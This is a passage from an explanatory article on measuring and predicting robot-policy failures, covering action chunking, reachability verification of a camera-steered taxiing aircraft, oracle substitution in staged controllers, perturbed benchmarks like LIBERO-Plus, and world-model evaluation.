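The guarantee also requires each chunk to be a sequence that some stable policy would produce on some model of the robot, though the model need not be accurate. The robot must then execute the chunk. If the policy predicts 50 actions and the robot carries out only one before the policy predicts again, the guarantee no longer holds. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which an arm hangs up a tool. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, while training the policy to predict further ahead made much less difference.

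They warn that chunking is "not a silver bullet", because it depends on the robot's own stability. Robot arms often have this stability, thanks to low-level controllers like the one that drives each of π0.7's joints towards its target. But the arm's stability doesn't extend to the objects around it. If the gripper knocks a can and it rolls off the table, that disturbance won't fade, however long the chunk is.

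For unstable robots, Zhang and colleagues propose adding small random disturbances to the robot's movements during some demonstrations, while recording the commands the demonstrator intended. The recordings then show how the demonstrator recovers from small errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that this also prevents errors from growing exponentially if the robot and the demonstrator behave smoothly and the demonstrator can recover. Unlike the method of Ross and colleagues, their method needs only one round of data collection.

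A popular explanation of why chunking helps is that a robot that looks again only every ten steps makes a tenth as many decisions, so it has fewer chances to go wrong. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* using delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but from a picture that is several steps old. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary single-step policy, so it shouldn't get the benefit of chunking if that benefit comes from making fewer decisions.

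They compared the policies on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on four difficult tasks from Robomimic, another simulated benchmark. They also tried a version that randomly picks, at each step, how old a picture to use. The table gives success rates in percent, with the best chunk length or delay for each.

| Task | Single step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
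|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-90 | 68.9 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 93.6 |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 96.7 |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0 | 85.4 | 80.8 | 82.4 |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3 | 12.6 | 7.9 | 12.1 |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0 | 75.2 | 51.6 | 71.8 |

On LIBERO-90, the fixed delay did better than chunks. On Tool Hang, it gained only half as much as chunks, but random delays gained nearly as much. Policies with random delays also make a new decision at every step, so a shorter task can't explain the gain there either. The pattern was similar on a real arm that put a carrot in a bowl, took bread out of a toaster and put sushi in a cup. In 50 rollouts per task and method, a fixed delay beat the single-step policy but generally fell short of chunks, while random delays matched or beat chunks.

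Lazzati and colleagues give two reasons why old pictures should be better than new ones. The first is that the robot had strayed less when an older picture was taken, so the picture looks more like the demonstrations. The second is that people pause. In one task the demonstrator reaches the handle of a drawer, waits for several steps and then pulls. All the pictures during the wait look alike, so a policy that sees only the latest one can't tell when the wait should end. A picture from before the pause contains more information about the timing. They attribute the remaining benefit of chunks to mixing predictions from pictures of different ages, which tends to be more reliable than predicting from pictures of any one age.

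They also prove that chunks and fixed delays have the same upper limit on error growth when the robot doesn't amplify disturbances but may not shrink them either. Over H steps, with a chunk or delay of k steps, errors grow by a factor of at most about (k + 1)^(H/k), while for a single-step policy the factor can be as large as 2^H. With 100 steps and k = 20, the limit for chunks and delays is about 4 million, while the single-step factor can reach about 10^30. Neither figure is a useful forecast for a real arm, but the shared limit for chunks and delays supports the experiments.

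Zhang and colleagues' guarantee is still valid, since it gives conditions under which chunking is enough. It doesn't show that chunking is necessary, and the delay experiments, which ran at 15 to 20 actions a second, are good evidence that it often isn't. At 50 to 60 actions a second, however, delayed policies didn't perform as well as chunked ones, perhaps because people don't revise their movements that often, so neighbouring actions belong together. π0.7 also runs at that speed, so the delay explanation may not apply to it.

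This research helps a designer choose a controller with a better average success rate, but it doesn't make the robot react faster when someone moves the basket. At 20 actions a second, a policy with a fixed delay of ten steps always reacts half a second late.

### Checking every state at once

A limit on average error does not rule out an occasional disaster. To show that a robot will never enter some dangerous state, a designer needs formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property. For closed loops, a common technique is reachability analysis, which works on a set of starting states rather than simulating just one. A program calculates every command the network could give in any of those states, and then calculates every state that could follow. It repeats this with the new set until it can show that the robot stays safe or the set includes a dangerous state.

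Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway by camera. Two numbers describe the aircraft's state, its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A neural network estimates both from a picture, and a fixed formula turns the estimates into a steering angle φ:

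φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The aircraft taxis at 5 metres a second, and its front and back wheels are 5 metres apart. In a step of Δt seconds, p changes by 5Δt·sin θ and θ changes by Δt·tan φ radians.

Suppose the aircraft is between 4 and 5 metres from the centre line, its heading is off by between 0° and 2°, and the network estimates both numbers correctly. The steering angle then lies between −4.6° and −3.0°. One second later, the aircraft is between 4 and 5.2 metres from the centre line, and adding the extremes gives a heading between −4.6° and −1.0°. Whichever of these states it started in, the aircraft has begun to turn back towards the centre. A real network's estimation errors widen the range of steering angles, and therefore the next set of states.

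The calculated range is also wider than the true one. The strongest steering happens only if the heading starts at 2°, but the calculation combined it with a heading of 0°. The combinations that can really occur give headings between −3.7° and −1.8°. Such overestimates are safe, because the calculated set always contains every state that is really possible. But they build up from step to step, and the result is inconclusive if the set reaches the edge of the runway, since the aircraft itself might never do so. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reduces the problem for the same taxiing system by analysing two steps together and by treating the network and the aircraft's motion as one combined function, so that each steering angle stays paired with its heading.

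Katz and colleagues divide the aircraft's possible states into small rectangular cells. Their program marks every cell that is off the runway, then repeatedly marks any cell from which the aircraft could reach a marked one, until no more can be marked. Any cell still unmarked is a provably safe starting point.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

This works for two numbers but not for pictures. The network's input is a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers. Dividing the range of each number into ten parts gives 100 cells for two numbers and 10^128 cells for 128 numbers. Most combinations of pixels look nothing like a runway, and nobody can write down a rule for the ones that do, so it is also unclear which cells to check.

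Katz and colleagues replaced the camera with a second neural network, called a generator. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers between −1 and 1 that allow for variations such as how much of a dashed centre line is visible, and outputs a picture. They trained it on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator, all from the same 200 metres of one runway. Feeding the generator's output into the steering network gives a combined network with four inputs instead of 128, which the cell method can handle. They used this combined network to prove that, for every picture the generator can produce, the aircraft will stay on the runway and move close to the centre within a few seconds.

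This is a strong result of its kind because it rules out a particular failure for a whole range of positions and headings, including ones that nobody tried. No number of test runs could do that. It gives designers what they need from a proof to foresee the kind of failure, or behaviour in untested situations, as long as the model includes those situations.

With only four inputs, the generator can produce just a small fraction of all possible 128-pixel images, and almost any random change to the pixels gives an image it can't produce. The proof doesn't cover those images, so it is compatible with an earlier finding, mentioned by Katz and colleagues, that certain sequences of pixel noise made a taxiing network steer an aircraft off the runway. The proof also doesn't cover snow, a parked vehicle or a different airport.

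Katz and colleagues test how well the generator stands in for the camera by calculating how far each training picture is from the nearest picture the generator can make. This is a good check against the simulator, but it doesn't measure how closely the simulator matches a real runway. The equations of motion are also simplified. They leave out crosswind and skidding tyres, so the proof doesn't apply to an aircraft that slides on a wet surface.

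In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied an experimental system that guides aircraft along taxiways. They replaced its camera and network with a table of error rates, which they made by running the network on a representative set of images and counting how often it confused one situation with another. For example, when the aircraft was left of the line, the network might put it on the left 95 times in 100, in the centre four times and on the right once. Combining such a table with the aircraft's motion gives a model made entirely of probabilities, and a program can calculate exactly how likely the model is to reach a bad state.

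Păsăreanu and colleagues' method yields a probability of failure, which is useful to a designer who wants to know the average success rate. The probability is correct if the error rates in the table match those the aircraft will meet, which the analysis assumes about the perception stage but can't establish. Katz and colleagues' method instead shows that a failure can't happen within their model.

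Changes in the light show how such an assumption can fail. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the network misjudges 2% of bright pictures and 30% of dark ones, that half the pictures are dark, and that the aircraft leaves the taxiway after three mistakes in a row. A single table gives an overall error rate of 16%, so if mistakes were independent, the chance of three in a row would be about 0.4%. But if it is dark now, it will still be dark a second later, so for an aircraft taxiing in the dark the chance is 2.7%, more than six times as high.

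*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) deals with this by making separate tables of error rates for bright and dark conditions. Its two examples are a simulated model race car and TaxiNet, the network in Boeing's experimental taxiing system. TaxiNet has 24 layers, against eight in the combined generator and steering network of the 2024 analysis. The number of layers hardly matters to the proof, because the analysis uses the tables in place of the network and doesn't pass sets of pictures through it. However, the designer has to assume that the images used to make the tables are typical.

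### Proofs for a robot in a kitchen

These taxiing studies show what a similar proof for π0.7 would need, though they don't mark the limit of what engineers can verify. Two numbers describe the aircraft well enough, but nobody has a short list of numbers that covers the cans, drawers, cloths and people in a kitchen. π0.7 can also take in 24 pictures at once. A generator that replaced its cameras would have to produce pictures of every kitchen the robot might enter, and the verification program would have to analyse that generator too, which would be a large network. Katz and colleagues' tools couldn't handle their original generator, so they had to train a smaller, simpler copy, whose pictures had only 128 pixels.

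The proof would also need equations for how a can rolls or a cloth folds. An engineer could use a learned world model instead, but the proof would then apply to the world model's predictions, and someone would still have to find out how closely they match what happens in the kitchen. The property to be proved also needs a mathematical definition. "Stays on the runway" translates easily into a range for p, but "doesn't make a mess" is much harder to define, and a robot could spill the soup while still satisfying a poor definition of it.

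None of this would tell a designer exactly how the robot will move. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains all possible movements instead of predicting which one will happen. A proof for one kitchen also would not show how well the robot copes with changes outside the model, which has to be measured in trials.

A designer can still prove useful things about the parts around a large network. Suppose a separate circuit limits the force of each motor, whatever command arrives. The designer can then prove a limit on how hard the arm could press on someone's hand by modelling the motors and the circuit, without modelling the backbone. The robot may still make other errors, such as spilling soup. Păsăreanu and colleagues take a related approach with "run-time guards", checks that operate while the aircraft is taxiing and are based on how the network behaves around particular inputs.

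## Experiments on robots built from several learned stages

A designer who can't prove much about a whole controller can still test its stages one at a time. If a controller has five stages that each work in 98% of tests, and their failures are independent, the chain works about 90% of the time (0.98⁵).

Dependence between failures has little effect on this estimate. If each of the five stages fails in 2% of the robot's rollouts, the success rate is at least 90%, when no two stages fail in the same rollout, and at most 98%, when all five always fail together. A more serious problem is that a learned stage may succeed less than 98% of the time inside the robot. An engineer might have tested a grasping network on outlines of cans that people drew by hand. In the robot, the network receives outlines from another network, which may cut off the lid when the light is poor. If each of the four later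 stages succeeds only 95% of the time on the inputs it receives in the robot, the whole chain works 80% of the time.

The estimate can also be too low, because a robot may be able to try again after a failure. *Atomic Policy* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller in which a vision-language model works out the state of the scene and the goal, a search program puts the steps in order, and a learned skill carries out each step. A vision-language model also checks the result and can trigger a new plan. In simulation, an arm succeeded 64.0% of the time at opening a drawer, putting a cube inside and closing the drawer. With the same skills but no replanning, it succeeded 17.8% of the time.

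Multiplying the success rates of separately tested skills sometimes gives about the right success rate for the whole task. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Step Humanoid Manipulation*, Schakkal, Zandonati and colleagues (2025) had a humanoid robot move a bag from one table to another. Tested separately, its picking skill succeeded in 27 of 30 trials and its placing skill in 25 of 30, so multiplying predicts 75% for the whole task. The robot completed the whole task in 29 of 40 trials, or 73%. This is weak support for multiplying, because 29 successes in 40 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 57% to 84%. The two skills also learned from the two halves of the same recordings, so the placing skill had trained on situations much like those in which picking ends.

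### When a better stage makes the whole worse

Engineers usually expect that improving a part will improve the whole. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that it can do the opposite, even after engineers retrain everything that depends on the improved part. Let v be an upstream model, such as a network that estimates distances, and w a downstream model that uses its output, such as a pedestrian detector. Each has a test loss ℓ, which is lower for a better model. An engineer replaces v with v′ and retrains w by the same method to get w′. The change is a self-defeating improvement if, for at least one downstream model,

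ℓ(v′) ≤ ℓ(v) but ℓ(w′) > ℓ(w).

Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's avoidable error into three parts. In a made-up example, the best possible detector misses 2% of pedestrians, the best one that works from the output of the upstream model v misses 5%, the best one of the type the engineers chose misses 9%, and the one they trained misses 12%. The three parts are the gaps between successive rates, which are 3, 4 and 3 percentage points.

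| Part | Size | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream error | 5 − 2 = 3 points | v's output lacks information that the detector needs |
| Approximation error | 9 − 5 = 4 points | this type of detector is too simple to use all of v's output |
| Estimation error | 12 − 9 = 3 points | the detector had too little data, or training was imperfect |

A new v might lower the upstream error by 2 points but raise the approximation error by 5, because only a more complicated detector could use its output. The detector would then get worse even though its input had improved.

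In one of Wu and colleagues' toy cases, two upstream models feed a third. The example below uses the same mechanism, with invented cans and numbers. Each upstream model outputs whether a picture shows a soup can, and the downstream model receives only those two outputs.

| Pictures | Number | Model 1 | Model 2 | Improved model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup cans | 50 | yes | yes | yes |
| tomato sauce cans | 20 | yes | no | no |
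| red mugs | 10 | no | yes | yes |
| other objects | 20 | no | no | no |

At first, model 1 misclassifies 20 of the 100 pictures and model 2 misclassifies 10. The downstream model still gets all 100 right, because only soup cans get a yes from both models. The improved model 1 misclassifies only 10 pictures, but those are the red mugs, which now also get a yes from both models. The downstream model therefore receives the same input for red mugs and soup cans, so it will misclassify at least 10 pictures even if it is retrained.

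Wu and colleagues then found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. Its first network estimates disparity, which is how far each point shifts between the left and right pictures. A fixed formula, distance = C/disparity, converts disparity to distance, where C depends on the cameras. Detector networks then detect cars and pedestrians in the resulting 3D points. The researchers replaced a disparity network trained to minimise errors in distance with one trained to minimise errors in disparity, which lowered the average disparity error from 1.28 to 1.21. They retrained two types of detector on the output of each disparity network. The table gives average precision, a score out of 100, where higher is better.

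| Detector | Old disparity network | New disparity network | True disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

Three of the four scores fell and the fourth hardly changed, though the same detector's score on a view from above fell from 50.5 to 48.3.

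For cars, the likely cause is upstream error. If C is 400, a disparity of 40 means a distance of 10 m and a disparity of 8 means 50 m. Underestimating the disparity by 1 adds about 26 cm to the first distance and about 7 m to the second. The new network was more accurate within 20 m and less accurate beyond that, and most cars are far away.

The pedestrian result needs another explanation, because the test counted only people within 20 m, where the new network was better. But the detectors had also trained on people further away, whose shapes the new network had made noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the new network helped, raising Point-RCNN's score from 30.5 to 34.2 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.1 to 46.1. The same upgrade therefore hurt or helped depending on another network's training data, which testing the disparity network alone could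 not have revealed.

In milder examples from later robot experiments, a better stage brought little or no gain. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, gave a two-armed robot a new planner whose first predicted target was 28% more accurate than the old planner's. The robot succeeded in 46 of 60 trials, against 48 before. That difference is too small to show a decline, but the better predictions didn't visibly help. Zhang, Guo and colleagues replaced a low-cost vision-language model with GPT-6 Astra for planning and checking, and success on the drawer task rose from 64.0% to 65.0%.

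Customers of a hosted service like Physical Intelligence's would therefore need to test the whole robot again after a model update, even if the new model scores higher on the company's own tests.

### Replacing one stage with a person

When a staged robot fails, a researcher can look for the stage responsible by oracle substitution, which replaces one stage with a person or a module that always gives the right output and then runs the robot again. Suppose a robot succeeds 50% of the time with its own planner and 80% with a person doing the planning. The planner then accounts for 30 percentage points of failure and the executor for the remaining 20.

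*EDITH* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to a robot that responds to pointing and gaze. A person wearing smart glasses might say "Give me this muffin" while pointing at one of six. The planner, a commercial vision-language model, watches the video from the glasses and outputs a detailed instruction and the frame that best shows the person's choice. A VLA then carries out the instruction. The robot succeeded in 48.6% of trials across three tasks, with 48 trials per task.

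In further tests with two of the evaluators, a person supplied the correct instructions and frames. On average, the planner caused more of the failures than the executor, although the main source varied by task. Most of the planner's failures came from choosing a frame slightly before or after the right moment. In sorting tumblers into baskets, a large part of the executor's failures were simple handling errors. A designer can use these results to decide what to improve and to predict what kinds of failure will occur.

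Schakkal and colleagues instead assigned the humanoid's failures to stages by recording what went wrong in each trial. The most common cause was a skill failing, usually while grasping a bag in an unfamiliar position. The second most common was an error by the monitor, a vision-language model that checks about once a second whether a step is complete. It sometimes started the next step too early, for example when the bag was resting on the edge of the table. Planning errors were the least common. There were only 11 failures, so this order could easily change in another 40 trials.

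Oracle substitution, which replaces one stage with a perfect version, doesn't always give a unique division of blame between stages. Suppose the planner alone causes 20 of 50 failures, the executor alone causes 10, and the other 20 happen only because both are slightly off. Replacing the planner would prevent 40 failures, so the researcher would blame 40 on the planner and 10 on the executor. Replacing the executor instead would prevent 30, so the researcher would blame 30 on the executor and only 20 on the planner.

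A human planner can also adapt to the executor's weaknesses, so the result may depend on what the person can express. Chen and colleagues had a person command their executor, with at most one new command every two seconds. With the full range of commands, including movements and pixel coordinates, the person achieved nearly 100% success. When limited to the overall task description, the person did worse than with any other single type of command. A person planned and the same network executed in every case, so the difference must come from the commands.

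### Failures between planner and executor

In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the robot had to put a hammer on a towel but reached for a mushroom instead. A planner limited to ordinary subtasks could detect the mistake and output "drop the mushroom", but after that it could only repeat "reach for the hammer", and the executor would make the same mistake again. With a wider choice of commands, the planner could direct the arm right and up to the hammer's handle.

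Even a correct command can fail because of its wording. When Lee and colleagues removed the selected frame and gave the executor only the written instruction, success at serving muffins fell by 41.7 percentage points. The planner sometimes described the wrong muffin. At other times it described the right one in words that weren't in the executor's training data, and the executor often failed. A list of the objects and actions an executor can handle is therefore not enough to predict whether it will follow a planner's instructions.

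Giving a VLA more detail doesn't always help. Zhang, Guo and colleagues tested one that can receive image coordinates along with text, on tasks such as placing one object next to another. It succeeded 43.5% of the time with text alone and 27.5% when also given the coordinates of both objects from the first picture. Success rose to 48.5% when their planner supplied updated coordinates for one step at a time, along with checks and replanning.

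Xie and colleagues found that their robot did well even though its planned targets hardly mattered. They built a hierarchy from π0.5, an earlier VLA from Physical Intelligence. The planner outputs up to seven waypoints, each giving a target position for the arm, whether the gripper should be open or closed, and a number of steps. The executor turns each waypoint into actions, but it also receives information from the camera images and the instruction.

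To measure how much an input matters, they changed it while keeping all the others the same, including the random noise from which the executor starts. They then calculated

S = change in the actions after altering the input ÷ change in the actions after drawing new noise.

Replacing the target with the arm's current position gave an S of only 0.6%, compared with 281% for swapping the main camera image, 158% for changing the instruction, and 19% for adding four steps to the waypoint's duration. Removing every target during 500 rollouts of long simulated tasks left the success rate unchanged at 91.0%.

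An engineer reading this robot's log would see a sensible list of targets and might assume they caused the arm's movements. The targets may still help predict those movements, because the planner and the executor learned from the same demonstrations. But editing a target would barely change where the arm goes, and in an unfamiliar scene the targets and the movements might no longer match. Text that a robot writes before acting raises the same problem.

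Training did little to make the executor use the targets. If a scene in the demonstrations always appears with the same target, the images are enough to determine the right actions. Xie and colleagues tried to correct this by feeding the distance to the target into every layer of the executor. They tested an unrestricted version and a restricted one.

| Version | S for removing the target | Response to camera images, compared with the original | Success | Success lost without targets |
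|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0 points |
| Unrestricted path | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Restricted path | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The unrestricted version responded strongly to the target but was nearly useless. The correct actions add up to almost exactly the distance to the target, so the executor could match the demonstrations by dividing that distance into steps while making little use of the camera. It then couldn't correct its mistakes during a rollout. This version used the older planner, but that planner had reached 92.2% with the original executor, so the planner doesn't explain the failure.

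For the restricted version, the researchers added noise to the targets during training and left them out 15% of the time. They also let the new path affect only the early, rough part of the flow-matching computation. The executor then used the targets without losing most of its response to the images. On the real robot, success rose from 46 to 51 out of 60. That difference is too small to be sure of, and the researchers trained each version only once. The simulated result is stronger evidence that the repair works, at least for this hierarchy.

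### Separate stages or joint training

Schakkal and colleagues argue for separate stages because developers can inspect the plan and trace a failure to its source. Oracle substitution also requires a stage whose output a person can supply, and nobody could write down the activations that π0.7's backbone passes to its action expert.

Separate stages can also change which failures occur. Zhang, Guo and colleagues had a robot arm spell a word with letter blocks, using either a single network or their staged controller. The single networks failed in 39 of 40 trials, and 36 of those failures involved the wrong block, order or place. When the researchers changed the word, the arm often still spelled the one from the demonstrations. The staged controllers failed in 31 of 60 trials, and 25 of those failures were errors in grasping or placing. A designer could reasonably expect mostly handling errors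 from the staged robot and mostly spelling errors from the single-network one.

The staged controller doesn't improve performance on every task. In simulation, putting a π0.5 network under it raised the network's success rate from 1.0% to 26.0% at pushing five blocks to their targets, but lowered it from 40.0% to 16.3% on the drawer task. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of separating the stages, because the staged version also has an extra vision-language model, training data divided into steps, and the chance to replan.

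The argument for joint training is that it can use errors at the end of the chain to correct earlier stages. In the car example, training on the detector's errors could have made the disparity network more accurate at distant points. Wu and colleagues accept that this would sometimes solve the problem, but point out that two downstream tasks may need different things from the same network. Joint training may also be impractical when another company supplies one of the models.

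Joint training also does not guarantee that a readable plan affects the robot's actions. In Xie and colleagues' hierarchy, training signals from the executor reached the planner's backbone, but the targets still had almost no effect. The executor could improve through the image and language information it shared with the planner. Separate stages therefore make a robot's behaviour easier to foresee only if the messages between them influence what it does. Engineers can check this by altering a message, as Xie and colleagues did, but they also need to check that the robot still succeeds and responds to its cameras.

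*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to adapt a planner and a controller to each other. The planner outputs pictures of intermediate goals, and the controller tries to reach them. Each may work well alone, but a planner that learned from human demonstrations can propose goals that the controller can't reach. The method runs the two together, keeps only the successful attempts, and retrains both on them. The planner learns to propose scenes that the controller has reached, and the controller learns from actions that worked with that planner's goals.

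On CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 34 tasks, this system did better than a VLA twice its size, and people can still look at the pictures. However, the robot can reach a scene that looks right and still fail, because a picture may leave out something important. The controller has also adapted to one planner, so its test results may not hold if an engineer later swaps in a better one.

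## Trials, perturbed benchmarks and learned simulators

The most direct way to measure how often a robot fails is to run it many times and count the failures. Even if a robot puts the soup in the basket 50 times in a row, its failure rate could still be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of 50 successes is (1 − p)^50, which falls below 5% when p exceeds 5.8%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 5.8%.

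To lower this bound to 0.1%, a designer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. For a household robot that does 50 tasks a day, a failure rate of 5.8% means about three failures a day, while 0.1% means one every 20 days. Fifty successes in 50 runs are compatible with either rate. If one of the 50 runs fails, the bound rises to 9.1%.

These runs take a lot of people's time. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, in which 2,500 runs took 100 hours of human work. At that rate, 3,000 runs would take 120 hours and cover only one version of the network.

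Comparing two policies also takes many runs. If one policy succeeds in 45 of 50 runs and another in 40 of 50, the observed difference is 10 percentage points, but the true difference could plausibly be anything from 24 points in the first policy's favour to 4 points against it. An engineer would need about 200 runs of each policy to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 90% and 80%.

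All these figures assume that the test conditions match the conditions in which the robot will work. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a policy called ABot-M0 succeeded in all 500 runs on one set of simulated tasks, which gives an upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate. When the same tasks were altered with changes such as a moved camera or a different tabletop, it failed in 418 of 2,518 runs, or 17%. The 0.6% bound was correct only for the original tasks.

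### Changing the standard test

ABot-M0's 500 successes came from LIBERO, the simulated benchmark that researchers use most often to compare VLAs. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where the objects start. A policy can therefore score highly by repeating the demonstrated movements.

Researchers made new versions of the standard tasks by changing the objects' colour, texture or size, their starting positions, the wording of the instruction, the background, or the task itself. They tested three VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 runs per task. Policies that had scored above 90% on the standard tasks fell to 0% on some of the new ones, and changes in position and task reduced success the most. When the researchers moved the target object from its usual place, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded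 beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 never succeeded beyond about 0.4. On one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two policies never did.

The robots often failed by repeating what they had done in training. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the gripper closed on empty air where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still picked up the salad dressing. These are individual examples rather than counts, but a designer who knows about this tendency can predict roughly where the arm will go in an untested scene, which they couldn't do from a success rate alone.

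Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, built a larger set of 10,030 altered tasks with seven kinds of change. For example, they moved the camera up to twice as far away, swung it around the scene, or started the arm with its joints at different angles. On the standard tasks, π0 had scored 94.2% and OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, 97.6%. The table gives success rates in percent on the altered tasks for these two models, for OpenVLA-OFT after extra training on altered scenes, and for MCF-Proto, a newer VLA from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

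| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, retrained | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8 | 55.6 | 92.8 | 69.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0 | 21.7 | 30.3 | 66.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 80.1 |
| Light | 85.0 | 92.7 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Background | 81.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 84.0 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 68.7 | 77.6 | 82.1 |

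Changes in camera viewpoint and starting pose reduce the performance of π0 and OpenVLA-OFT far more than changes in lighting or background. Either of the first two changes requires the policy to map camera images to arm movements differently. MCF-Proto describes movements relative to a local frame computed from the image, so the same grasp can keep similar coordinates when the viewpoint changes. This may explain its better scores on starting pose.

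The fairly good scores for reworded instructions were misleading. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, and on one group of tasks it did about as well as before. Its success dropped a lot only on the longest tasks. They then changed the goal as well as the instruction, such as by asking for the tomato sauce in a scene where the demonstrations had always used the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually still went for the original object. A policy can pass a rewording test by ignoring the words, so a designer also needs a test in which the words change what the robot should do. To find out why a network ignores the words, researchers have to experiment on its activations.

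The retrained version of OpenVLA-OFT learned from more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes. It gained 37 points when the camera moved but only 9 points when the arm started in a different pose. The researchers generated these training scenes with the same automated process as the test scenes. The gains therefore show that a policy can learn to handle many of the changes its engineers anticipate, but they are weaker evidence about changes nobody anticipated, such as steam on the lens.

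In a home, several things may change at once. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time in ordinary scenes, 60% with a moved camera and 75% with noisy images. If the two changes had independent effects, the robot would succeed 50% of the time with both (0.60 × 0.75 ÷ 0.90). Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of changes, with 2,000 runs for each condition, and found that it consistently did worse than this kind of calculation would suggest. A designer who tests one change at a time will therefore tend to overestimate how often the robot will succeed in a home.

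Newer policies do better on these tests. Without any training on altered scenes, ABot-M0 succeeded in 80.0% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, compared with 69.6% for the best model that Fei and colleagues tested before their own retraining. That is still 17 points below its score of 96.8% on the standard tasks. It is useful to report this drop alongside the score, because a policy that starts with a low score can't fall as far. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, therefore measures changes from each policy's own score on unaltered tasks.

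### Predicting a drop from ordinary runs

The makers of a simulated benchmark can move a camera by editing a file. An engineer whose robot works in a particular kitchen usually has no simulator of it, and *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) notes that building an accurate one can take months. Red teaming means deliberately looking for a system's weaknesses. The paper's method runs a policy only in ordinary conditions and uses those runs to predict how well the policy would do in other conditions.

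The prediction relies on an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual an observation is. The method sets the threshold for an unusual score using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that limits the rate of false alarms. For example, an engineer might collect 99 scores in ordinary conditions and set the threshold at the 95th lowest. A new score from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it will exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. The engineer could then digitally darken the recorded pictures and score them again. If half of the new scores exceed the threshold, the policy will probably do worse in a dark kitchen.

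The 5% limit applies only to false alarms in ordinary conditions, so it doesn't guarantee anything about failures. A policy may cope well with a strange picture, or fail on one that looks ordinary. Edited pictures also can't show an invisible change, such as a much heavier can. To learn how far to trust the forecasts, an engineer would still have to run the robot in some of the changed conditions and compare the results. Engineers can also use detectors during a run, as Agia does to raise an alarm before a failure.

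### Running a policy inside a learned world model

Engineers can also test a policy in a learned world model, which takes the place of the real robot and its surroundings. A closed-loop test in a world model works as follows:

1. The engineer supplies a real first picture, for example of a soup can next to a basket.
2. The policy takes in the picture and the instruction and outputs an action chunk.
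3. The world model predicts the pictures that would follow if the robot carried out those actions.
4. The policy takes in the predicted pictures and outputs the next chunk, and the two networks keep alternating until the task ends.
5. A person or a vision-language model watches the resulting video and scores it.

In the benchmark that Ma and colleagues built, a complete run takes about 20 to 30 rounds of prediction. An error in one round becomes part of the input to the next. If each round had a 98% chance of being accurate, all 25 rounds of a run would be accurate only about 60% of the time. Ma and colleagues found that, for a useful evaluation, following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more than making short clips look realistic.

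World models also tend to be too optimistic, because they learn mostly from successful demonstrations. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, call the most common error in such models "hallucinated success". Suppose a policy closes the gripper just beside a can. In the demonstrations, the can nearly always rose with the gripper, so the world model may show it rising this time too. A designer who trusts the video will think the policy works.

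Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, used a separate network to infer the arm's movements from a world model's generated video, and compared these with the actions the model had received. For an earlier world model called OSCAR, the mismatch was 0.445 in successful runs and 0.712 in failed ones. OSCAR's videos therefore followed the robot's actions less closely in failed runs, where a designer most needs to see what went wrong.

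### How well predicted success rates match real ones

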